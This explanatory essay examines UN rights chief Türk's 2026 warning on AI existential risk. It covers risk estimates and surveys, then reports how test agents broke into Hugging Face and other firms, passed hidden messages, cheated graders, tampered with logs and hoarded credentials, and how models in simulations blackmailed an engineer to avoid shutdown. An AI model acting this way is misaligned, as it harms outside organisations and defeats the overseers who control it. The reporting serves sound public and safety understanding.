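Türk named nobody, but some reports did. Politis' *UN Rights Chief Warns Advanced AI Could Threaten Humanity* mentions Sam Altman, an obvious candidate. In February 2015, before he helped found OpenAI, Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Elon Musk told American state governors in July 2017 that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of civilisation. Dario Amodei said in October 2023 that he saw a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. His figure covered misuse and conflict between countries as well as failures of the AI itself, so it is not an estimate of how likely AI is to escape control. The 2025 treaty proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* collects all three statements.

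Other well-known estimates vary widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the arguments, lists Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, at 10–20% and Musk at 10–30%. It lists Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for years and thinks the fear is unfounded, at less than 0.01%.

The list also gives 46% for Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. He published that number in April 2023 as his probability that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance that most people would die in that period at 20%. Readers would get quite different ideas of his views depending on which figure they saw, and the same is probably true of most people on such lists.

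The warnings had become more frequent in the months before Türk spoke. In June 2026 Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when safety work needed time to catch up, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. On 28 July more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that later had 1,386 signatories. They saw a real risk that AI development would accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control" the results. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Amodei signed, as did other Anthropic co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Meta's AI unit. Türk may well have had this statement in mind, since it came only six weeks before his speech. *Pacing the Frontier* does not mention extinction,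 unlike the one-sentence statement of 2023 that many of the same companies' leaders signed.

Warnings about extinction from people who sell AI call for caution, mainly because skill at building AI models does not make anyone good at forecasting what society will do with them. Commercial motives are a weaker reason for doubt. Claiming that AI is powerful enough to end the world does make it sound impressive to investors, and strict rules can favour companies that are already ahead. But the July statement asks the US government to support tools for slowing these people's own work, which does not fit a commercial motive well. Several of them also held these views before they had anything to sell. The idea itself dates back at least to 1965, when I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, described runaway machine intelligence.

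Insiders have continued to speak out since September. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic a day after the speech, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the reaction as an online panic. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%.

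### What researchers think when someone asks them

The views of prominent people may not be typical of their profession. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the largest survey with estimates of extinction risk. All had recently published at leading AI conferences or journals, and about 15% of those invited took part. One version of the question on extinction asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The 1,321 people who got this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A minority gave very high estimates, which raised the mean well above the median.

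Some respondents were asked a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10%, higher than for the broader question, although a narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. The two groups were different people, but the result suggests that many of them came up with a number on the spot. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

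Critics object to more than the survey's arithmetic. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI poses such a threat, and it connects the survey to effective altruism, a movement that has put much of its money and effort into the subject. A question can plant an idea, but surveys that never mention extinction have their own problem, because they can lead people to overlook it.

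University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers from more than 90 countries in the summer of 2024. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% saw them as about equal, and 9% saw more risks. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that existential threats did not dominate the answers to an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" This indicates that most researchers are not preoccupied with extinction, but it doesn't contradict the median of 5%. A person can give extinction a 5% chance, expect AI to do more good than harm, and worry most about misinformation. Among the researchers in the 2023 survey who leaned towards good outcomes, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad ones.

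Both surveys took place before the agents and research automation that now trouble insiders, so neither is a good guide to opinion in late 2026. In a newer survey, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). That is an opinion about policy, and people can hold it for reasons other than existential risk, such as jobs or security. In a survey of American national security practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), 61% thought the probability of AI catastrophe had already reached the threshold they would set for the push to maintain US leadership in AI. According to IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the survey closed before the recent incidents in which developers lost control of frontier models.

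Survey results can depend more on who is asked than on anything else. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% before the speakers began, while researchers had given 16.2% when asked nearly the same question.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that all such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can price the risk of a car accident because there have been millions of accidents. AI has never caused an extinction, and there is no agreed theory from which to derive the probability that it will, so the estimates are guesses, and averaging them doesn't change that. This objection seems right about the precise figures, but it applies equally to anyone who puts the risk at almost zero. Türk said only that AI "could" pose an existential risk, and that claim requires only that no step in the argument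 is known to be false.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor also made the best general case against the insiders' view, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to be as important as electricity, but to take decades to spread, as electricity did, because hospitals, courts and factories have to reorganise their work before they benefit, and have good reasons to be careful where mistakes can kill people. On this view, society will have time to notice and respond to failures while they are small.

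Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the existential argument mainly about control. That argument assumes that intelligence brings power, so a sufficiently intelligent system could achieve any goal it had. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that power depends on resources, access and permission, which people can withhold. They list ordinary engineering methods such as limiting what a program can reach, monitoring it, auditing it and building in circuit breakers, none of which requires a model with perfect aims. They also think people would notice a system with badly wrong aims long before it could seize power, because it would keep failing at lesser jobs. And they expect reckless companies to do worse in the market to some extent, as happened with self-driving cars, where the more cautious Waymo outlasted rivals that had serious accidents.

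They also argue that the best defences against misuse are in email filters and banks, not in the model, because a request for a persuasive email often looks the same whether it is for marketing or for fraud. For the same reason, they distrust plans to keep powerful AI in few hands. Such plans create a single point of failure and concentrate power, which is also Türk's complaint about the handful of men.

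These arguments have decent replies. Hospitals may adopt AI slowly, but AI companies adopt their own tools at once, and AI research is where the insiders expect trouble to start. The claim that bad aims will show up early assumes that the system isn't behaving well just to pass its tests. People can withhold access only if they want to, and companies get more work out of their agents by giving them more freedom, so commercial pressure tends to weaken the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. In July 2026, AI agents got out of OpenAI's test environment even though the company had intended to contain them and had every reason to do it well.

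In a guide published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified that "normal" did not mean trivial or predictable. That November they wrote an essay with some of the researchers behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which self-improving AI may wipe out humanity within a few years. The two sides agreed that AI would stop being a normal technology if companies soon built and deployed AI that could do everything people can. They also agreed that nobody had solved the problem of giving AI reliable aims, that AI should not control critical systems, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad. Their main disagreements are over whether AI that capable is near and whether ordinary controls would contain it.

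Progress since then supports the insiders on the first point. Sceptics who said in 2025 that AI would be unable to do advanced research for a long time now have a poor case. The argument about control and slow adoption has held up better because it never depended on AI being weak.

Some opponents of new rules make a simpler objection, which AIPI also reports. They say early regulation would give up real benefits, such as small businesses being able to do what once took large firms, and would hand China a strategic advantage. Someone could accept this objection and still believe every step of the case for existential risk.

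### What Türk and his office meant

Türk and his office used "existential" in a different sense each time. In the speech, he described a risk "to humanity". His spokeswoman gave disruption to infrastructure and democratic institutions as examples, and Farge also quotes her on "dangerous agent-training behaviours" in the OpenAI incident. A week later, in his open letter, Türk wrote of "greater existential risks to every aspect of our lives".

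The insiders' argument supports only the first of these, and only as a possibility. The spokeswoman's claim doesn't depend on that argument, since a hastily installed AI system could black out a city through a simple error. Such failures are relevant to humanity's survival only if they are early signs of systems that people won't be able to correct, which may have been her point when she said that abilities were outrunning safeguards.

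The letter's phrase is the vaguest. The end of humanity would obviously affect every aspect of life, but Türk went on to say that AI threatened the rights to life, food, privacy, health and security, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). The argument about runaway AI does not address wrongs such as a company's misuse of someone's data. The letter also included the stronger idea. Türk warned of "irreversible change" affecting future generations, as The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) reports, and irreversibility separates an existential risk from other serious ones.

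Türk had spoken loosely about AI's dangers before. On 24 November 2025, at a UN forum on business and human rights in Geneva, he warned that generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, could become "a modern-day Frankenstein's monster". Kurdistan24's *UN Rights Chief Warns Generative AI Could Become “A Modern-Day Frankenstein's Monster”* interprets the image as AI escaping human control, but that reading seems to be the outlet's own. The threats Türk listed were to privacy, political participation, free expression and work. UN News' *AI misuse and corporate influence present ‘clear and present’ challenge* covers the same speech as a warning about corporate power and the misuse of AI for profit or politics, and does not mention extinction. Türk also complained in the speech about wealth piling up among "a handful of players", much as he would refer to a handful of men ten months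 later.

In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, an interviewer asked Türk for the biggest human rights risks from AI. He named inequity first, then bias and discrimination (Sharma 2026, *AI must be based on inclusivity, accountability and global standards*). Frankenstein's monster came up again, and this time he explained it himself: "you develop something that you don't control anymore." But his example was the hatred against the Rohingya on social media in Myanmar, which people posted and a company failed to stop. He came closer to his later view when he warned of wars "no longer controlled by humans".

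He also compared AI with medicines, which companies must test for years before selling, and wanted developers to assess the effects on human rights when they design, release and market a product. His office's report on AI focuses on discrimination, mass surveillance, workplace monitoring and automated decisions by public authorities, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*.

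The September speech went further than Türk's earlier statements on this record. He had talked about loss of control before, but he had not said that humanity's existence was at stake. He didn't explain the change, but the most likely reasons are the employees' statement and the OpenAI incident, both in July.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Many people who share Türk's concern for human rights dislike talk of existential risk from AI. In a 2023 editorial, Nature argued that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build it, attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. It also said such talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Others point to discrimination, privacy and workers' rights, where people are being harmed now and regulators could act on existing evidence.

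Türk's speech looks like an example of existential risk drawing attention away from AI's present harms, since it had only one sentence on employment, democracy and the environment. It offered nothing to a warehouse worker whose pay depends on an opaque scoring program. But few newspapers would have reported a UN official's remarks on AI and employment practices, and the existential warning drew some of them to the rest of what he said.

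*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich, provides the best evidence on whether worry about existential risk displaces worry about present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern throughout.

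That counts against the simplest version of the objection, in which the public has a fixed amount of worry. Researchers seem to be the same, since more than half of those in the 2023 survey thought that AI's effects on misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern. An American poll from September 2026, after the extinction debate had reached a mass audience, found people worried about jobs and keen to slow AI without stopping it (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*). But the objection could still be right about legislatures and regulators, whose work is very different from reading a few headlines. A parliamentary committee has a limited number of sessions, a regulator has a limited staff, and nobody seems to have measured well whether extinction takes up time that discrimination would otherwise get.

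Some safeguards address both present harms and existential risk. If outsiders can inspect a model, they can look for bias as well as dangerous abilities. If companies must report serious incidents, the reports will cover a wrongful arrest as well as a model's escape from human control. *AI 2027* describes a future that Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect, but both sides agreed on transparency and audits, which suggests that the case for these measures doesn't depend on who is right. AIPI notes that supporters of safeguards also cite job losses and the demands of data centres to strengthen their case.

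Measures against extinction only partly overlap with measures against AI's present harms, though. Perfectly controllable AI might put more people out of work than unreliable AI, since employers would trust it with more. A limit on training the largest models does nothing for someone refused a loan by a cheap, ten-year-old algorithm. Anyone with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between the two at some point. A contributor to a collection from the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) would always put preventing extinction first, because no other effort matters if humanity is gone. Few people would run a human rights office on that principle, which, taken literally, would let a small and very uncertain probability override every certain harm.

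Türk's own field has a more workable rule. Under the UN's principles on business and human rights, companies should judge harm by its scale, how many people it affects, and whether it can be put right. When they can't deal with everything at once, they should start with the harms that are most severe or that delay would make irreparable. *Existential risk or tool for inclusive prosperity?*, from the IHRB, an institute that works on these principles, treats AI as a human rights challenge that includes both extinction and present harms. Under the UN principles, extinction would be as severe as a harm can be, and a company could not dismiss it merely because it is unlikely. But the company would also have to answer for the harm already happening to workers and loan applicants.

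## AI agents that left their test environments

Türk's first example of AI that is "too powerful" was almost certainly the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during a test. Anthropic and Meta then reported that their models had also entered other organisations' systems. These cases differ a good deal, and not all of them support his conclusion.

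### The break-in at Hugging Face

The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well AI can attack software. In each of its 898 tasks, a model must break into a program and retrieve a hidden answer. Before July, 198 of the tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model. OpenAI tested its models without many of the safeguards in its customers' versions because it wanted to know the most dangerous things the models could do. The agents that did most of the damage ran on a research model that the company never intended to release.

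OpenAI published its full account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. Agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to leave each other messages, and then a way onto the internet, where they looked for the answers to the test. From 11 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, gained full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. According to the account's own timeline, however, the agents had wider access, equivalent to an administrator's, across several clusters of servers. Some agents also copied private test data into a public dataset.

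Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew about it. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the whole attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, which the company had detected and analysed largely with its own AI. It had found no tampering with its public models and datasets. On 19 July an alert at OpenAI led staff there to the agents. They connected the agents to the intrusion the next day, nine days after the agents had first run code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI told Hugging Face and went public on 21 July.

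Hugging Face was one of several outsiders affected. An agent took control of an application that a third party was running on Modal, a cloud platform, and OpenAI (2026) reported that agents had entered four accounts on four other services. The agents also gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part and argued that AI safety would be solved in the open, with wide access to AI for people defending their systems. His company runs a platform for sharing models, so this view is to be expected, but he had some evidence for it because his staff had used open-source models to work out what the intruders had done.

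OpenAI's explanation changed over the summer. In July, it described its models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test and the test environment as highly isolated. By late August, it was calling the behaviour misaligned and admitting that it had missed warnings. One of its teams had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not grasp what this meant, and testing resumed. OpenAI also has software that monitors the reasoning its models write out as they work, but it was not running this software on the tests. The company estimates that the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

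OpenAI now requires such monitoring for tests and training in which its more capable models use tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they should pause the activity. The company also paused part of the training of its latest models, and in late August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. These steps slow OpenAI down while it competes with other developers, which suggests that it was serious when it called the incident a "warning shot".

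OpenAI also let three outside researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, spend six days on its premises, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised channel between 7 and 13 July. They had a general method of cheating on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their answers, and also tried to tamper with logs.

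Other figures for the number of agents differ, probably because they cover different things. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* covers only the agents that took part in the attack, while Axios reports thousands of agents and more than 70,000 messages, possibly over a longer period.

Breaking in to cheat did not raise their scores. Most of the agents already had the right answers, but they had read about the test online and reasoned that the scoring program would also check how they had found those answers. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this.

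### Anthropic, Meta and a shared contractor

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, the earliest in April, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organisations by publication, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

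The test machines were connected to the internet because Anthropic and Irregular, a firm that runs such tests for AI developers, had misunderstood each other about the set-up. Claude therefore did not break out of the test environment to get online. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that the machines were offline. The models' task was to break into a fictional company, and while looking for it they used basic techniques to break into real ones.

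The three models behaved differently. Opus 4.7, the oldest, took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. It carried on even though its written reasoning shows that it recognised the company as real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to gain further access. Early in the run it had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then decided it must be in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it worked out that the company was not part of the exercise.

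Meta made a similar disclosure on 5 August. One of its models had hacked another company after a mistake by Irregular gave the model internet access, according to CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, a Reuters report. Irregular said the model had not escaped and had done nothing sophisticated. eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* points out that Meta did not name the hacked company or say whether any data was exposed.

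A day earlier, OpenAI had reported two more cases of its own, one in a test with Irregular and one at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models (Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*). Tests with Irregular had therefore gone wrong at all three companies, and this shared contractor makes the summer's incidents somewhat weaker evidence of a general problem with AI agents.

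The problem extends beyond one contractor. METR has collected 44 cases in which big developers' agents escaped from tests, made up results or did something their users had not wanted, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The category is broad, and a faked result is much less serious than a break-in.

### The official inquiries

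Fifteen state attorneys general, all from Republican-led states, were the first to act in the United States. They warned Sam Altman to preserve evidence, as Mack (2026) reported on 3 August in *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. The warning covers every record of the incident, including any notes that an agent left "for future versions of itself" when it escaped OpenAI's controls, according to Stan (2026) in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*. Such a notice makes it risky for a company to delete anything that a court might later want to see, but it does not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

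CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the state's attorney general issued a subpoena, a legal order to supply evidence. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising an Axios report, says the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, demanded documents on safety incidents from both companies on 14 October. It also mentions a legal nonprofit's lawsuit against OpenAI under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Laws against hacking generally punish people who knowingly break in, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the court may have to decide whether a company is responsible for a break-in that no human ordered.

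The European Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, Reuters reported (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). On 2 August it gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of the most capable models. In early September it sent its first requests for information to companies it did not name, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacks and had found the documents they volunteered insufficient.

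Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report described by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The European Commission officially says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. It could fine them up to 3% of yearly sales if it found they had broken the rules.

The companies may not have broken the EU's AI Act, because it exempts research, testing and development. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes during development as one that a company has put into service. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not interfere with the testing itself, but that the Act applies once an escaped model affects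 the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers there. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission likens this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Bloomberg's sources suggest another possible breach, that the companies failed to assess risks properly during their internal research.

Scannell's reading seems closer to how the Act works, since the Act mainly regulates products that companies put on the market. The laboratory comparison is sensible, but people harmed by a leak would usually rely on rules about laboratories or damages rather than rules about selling medicines. The Commission's argument is also weaker against Anthropic unless one of the three organisations was in the EU, and the Commission has asked about this.

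If Scannell is right, though, the Act leaves a gap during tests like these, when models have the fewest safeguards. OpenAI's research model would never have come under the Act, because the company never meant to sell it. But if closing the gap brought heavy legal duties for testing dangerous skills, some developers might do less of it, and these tests are one of the main ways to find out what a model can do.

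### Does an escape show that AI is too powerful?

The Anthropic and Meta cases provide almost no evidence about whether AI is too powerful, because someone had left a way out of the test environments and a much weaker model might also have got out. Running weaker models in the same environments would test this. Weaker models very likely would not have got out in OpenAI's case, because the agents had to find and combine several previously unknown flaws. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open-source ones, to match that ability soon.

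Some security specialists see mostly old mistakes in these incidents. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends long-standing precautions, such as isolating machines that run untrusted code and limiting what each credential can access. On this view, only the attacker's speed and autonomy are new. The security expert Katie Moussouris told Fortune (2026) she was surprised that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not watched their models more closely. The missed warning in May and the monitoring software that was not running both support her point.

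Poor containment explains how the agents could get out, but not why they tried. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and supporting software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. A model with the same abilities can therefore be far more or far less inclined to break in. This does not prove that normal safeguards work, because instructions change what a model attempts but do not block an attack. Even a hundredth of the rate is too high for a company that runs hundreds of thousands of such tests.

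The agents' written reasoning gives the most direct evidence that they disregarded limits they had recognised. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but continued because it might yield the solution. Another waited until a fellow agent posted "GO", which it took as authorisation. Others refused to take part and called the hacking "clearly unethical". OpenAI attributes the bad behaviour partly to training, since complex cheating became more common during a run that contributed to the research model, and the training then reinforced it. The agents also rarely gave up, and 93% of the tasks they discussed with each other during the incident were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

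The agents were looking for test answers, and their behavior doesn't look like an attempt to gain freedom. They resembled the boat-racing program that went in circles for points, a comparison OpenAI itself makes. But some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. The argument for existential risk predicts this, because access helps with almost any aim. The confirmation is modest because the test rewards hacking, but the behavior occurred on real servers and nobody had staged it.

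Researchers would have to change one condition at a time to distinguish a disregard for limits from the other explanations. They could tell a model exactly which systems are off limits, or let it report that a task is impossible, and see whether it still leaves the test environment. They would also want to examine what its training had rewarded. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. The six-day visit was a useful start, but it left little time to explain the behaviour of more than a thousand agents.

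OpenAI blamed both the models' behaviour and its own missing safeguards, which fits the evidence. Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which means giving the models the right aims. That is mostly fair, because Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which identified the target as real in all four of its runs and never stopped because of this. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic gives this explanation for all four runs but doesn't report the model's reasoning in the other two. Anthropic was in talks with METR about an independent review, which might settle the point.

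Anthropic also notes that its newest model was the one that stopped. But the three models faced different situations, and the company warns against reading much into the comparison.

Türk's inference therefore holds for OpenAI's agents only if "too powerful" means too powerful for the safeguards around them. The break-in probably happened only because the agents were skilled, ignored limits and lacked monitoring. His spokeswoman described the problem better when she said that capabilities seemed to be advancing faster than safeguards.

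The right government response depends on which explanation is correct. If the problem is the agents' ability, the natural remedy is to limit what companies may build or release, and the limit would have to cover open-source developers before they catch up. If the problem is containment, governments could set security standards for test environments and for contractors such as Irregular, and require companies to report break-ins. These measures are the easiest remedy because they need no scientific breakthrough, and they would probably have prevented the Anthropic and Meta cases.

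If models ignore limits that they recognise, stronger containment will only delay further incidents. Researchers told Axios that stronger security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. In that case, rules would have to cover training too, for example by requiring a developer to show, before training a model further, that it stops when a task is impossible or off limits. The rules would also have to cover models that never go on sale. One of the independent investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and thought it might be the last.

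## The experiments in which models resorted to blackmail

Türk's other example of AI that is "too powerful" was AI that "blackmails developers to prevent itself from being turned off". All the known cases come from simulations in which researchers invented the people, companies and emails. Türk mentioned the blackmail in the same sentence as AI that escapes its test environment, which had really happened in July, so a delegate who didn't follow AI could easily have taken both for real events.

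Two experiments by Anthropic fit Türk's description. Gizmodo linked his remark to the one from June 2025, which tested 16 models in a scenario where the victim was a company executive. In the other, from May 2025, the victim was an engineer, which fits Türk's word "developers" slightly better. But the engineer worked at a fictional company that used the model as an assistant, and the scenario did not make him or her one of the model's developers.

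### The two simulations

Anthropic described the first test in its May 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model. The researchers asked Claude to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that the company would soon replace it with a new AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. They also instructed Claude to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

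Claude often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said the new system was more capable and had the same values, and more often when they implied that the values differed. Earlier Claude models had also tried blackmail, but less often. The 84% rate applies only to a scenario that Anthropic had built to produce blackmail. The report calls such extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit", and the company saw no sign of the tendency in ordinary use.

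The June study put models from several companies into a similar story. *Thought Branches* (2025), a paper on how models reason, adapted the prompt and reproduces part of it. The model is "Alex", an assistant at a firm called Summit Bridge, and can read and send company email. It learns that the firm plans to shut it down and that the chief technology officer responsible has something to hide. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that in the original study the officer was Kyle Johnson, who was having an affair and intended to wipe the system at five o'clock that afternoon. In the main version, the firm had also adopted a new strategy that conflicted with Alex's instructed goal of serving American interests.

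The first five rates below come from VentureBeat. The last three come from a republished news report, *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail*. Those three apply to versions of the scenario that Anthropic adapted for those models.

| Model | Developer | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
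| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 12% (adapted) |
| o3 | OpenAI | 9% (adapted) |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 1% (adapted) |

The researchers also tested the conflict over goals and the threat of replacement separately. Some models still blackmailed the executive when the newer model set to replace them had the same goals, so a conflict over goals wasn't necessary for blackmail. The threat of replacement wasn't necessary for misconduct either. In another scenario, about a military contractor, all 16 models leaked confidential documents at least some of the time when the company's new direction conflicted with their goals, even though nobody planned to replace them. But that scenario tested leaking, so it is little evidence of whether a model would blackmail someone without a threat to its own operation.

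A low blackmail rate did not always mean good behaviour. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 made no threat but emailed the executive's wife about the affair, pretending to be an automated system that was following company policy. In the most extreme scenario, an executive was in mortal danger in a server room, and most of the models let him die by cancelling the emergency alert.

### Did the models have a choice?

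Researchers deliberately limited the models' options in both tests. According to Anthropic's report, Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred ethical ways of staying in service, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The researchers removed those options, so it could only try blackmail or accept its replacement. Fortune (2025) called the May test "highly contrived" but concluded that it showed the model was capable of unethical strategic reasoning under these conditions. A second Fortune article (2025) reports that Anthropic acknowledged deliberately limiting the models' choices in the June study too.

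The scenario also resembles the opening of a thriller. The model finds an affair and a five o'clock deadline in the same inbox, and anyone who has seen a few films would expect blackmail to follow. A model that has learned from enormous amounts of fiction might send the threat because it seems to fit the story.

A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the writer Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). It evidently worked, since the UN's human rights chief was describing the result to governments more than a year later. A wish to persuade doesn't make the results false, but the researchers chose the scenario for its effect, so neither 84% nor 96% is an estimate of how often AI models blackmail people.

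The researchers defended the study mainly by arguing that models from competing companies behaved alike, so the cause was unlikely to be one company's methods. Some models also recognised the problem before going ahead. Grok 3 Beta, for example, called its plan "risky and unethical" in its written reasoning.

The much lower rates for o3, o4-mini and Llama 4 Maverick weaken the argument from consistency, although the scenarios were adapted, so the rates cannot be compared exactly. According to the news report, o3 and o4-mini may have had low rates because OpenAI trains some models to consider its safety rules before they answer.

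A better defence is that one of the two remaining options was harmless. The models could have answered the emails and let the shutdown happen, but several of them did not in most of their runs. When the researchers told the models not to endanger people or use anyone's private affairs as leverage, blackmail fell from 96% to 37%, according to VentureBeat. Blackmailing someone more than a third of the time despite an explicit prohibition is a real fault, even in a contrived setting.

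Two of the researchers, Benjamin Wright and Aengus Lynch, made only modest claims about the practical danger. Wright told VentureBeat that they had left out ordinary safeguards, such as monitoring what the agent sends. Lynch said that permission barriers mostly kept the AI systems of the time from taking such actions. Both points are less reassuring in late 2026, when companies give agents far more freedom.

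### Training the behaviour away

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic investigated the cause of the blackmail and tried to remove it. They concluded that the company's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations with users, had too few examples of Claude working as an agent with tools. They think that in an unfamiliar setting Claude fell back on what it had learned from the text it first trained on, including science fiction in which AI behaves badly. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. This gives some support to the thriller explanation, and the name "Alex" in the June study may have raised Claude's blackmail rate in the same way.

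But a model that is playing a role can still do damage, because an agent connected to a real email account would send a real threat even if it treated the situation as fiction. The Next Web (2026) makes a similar point.

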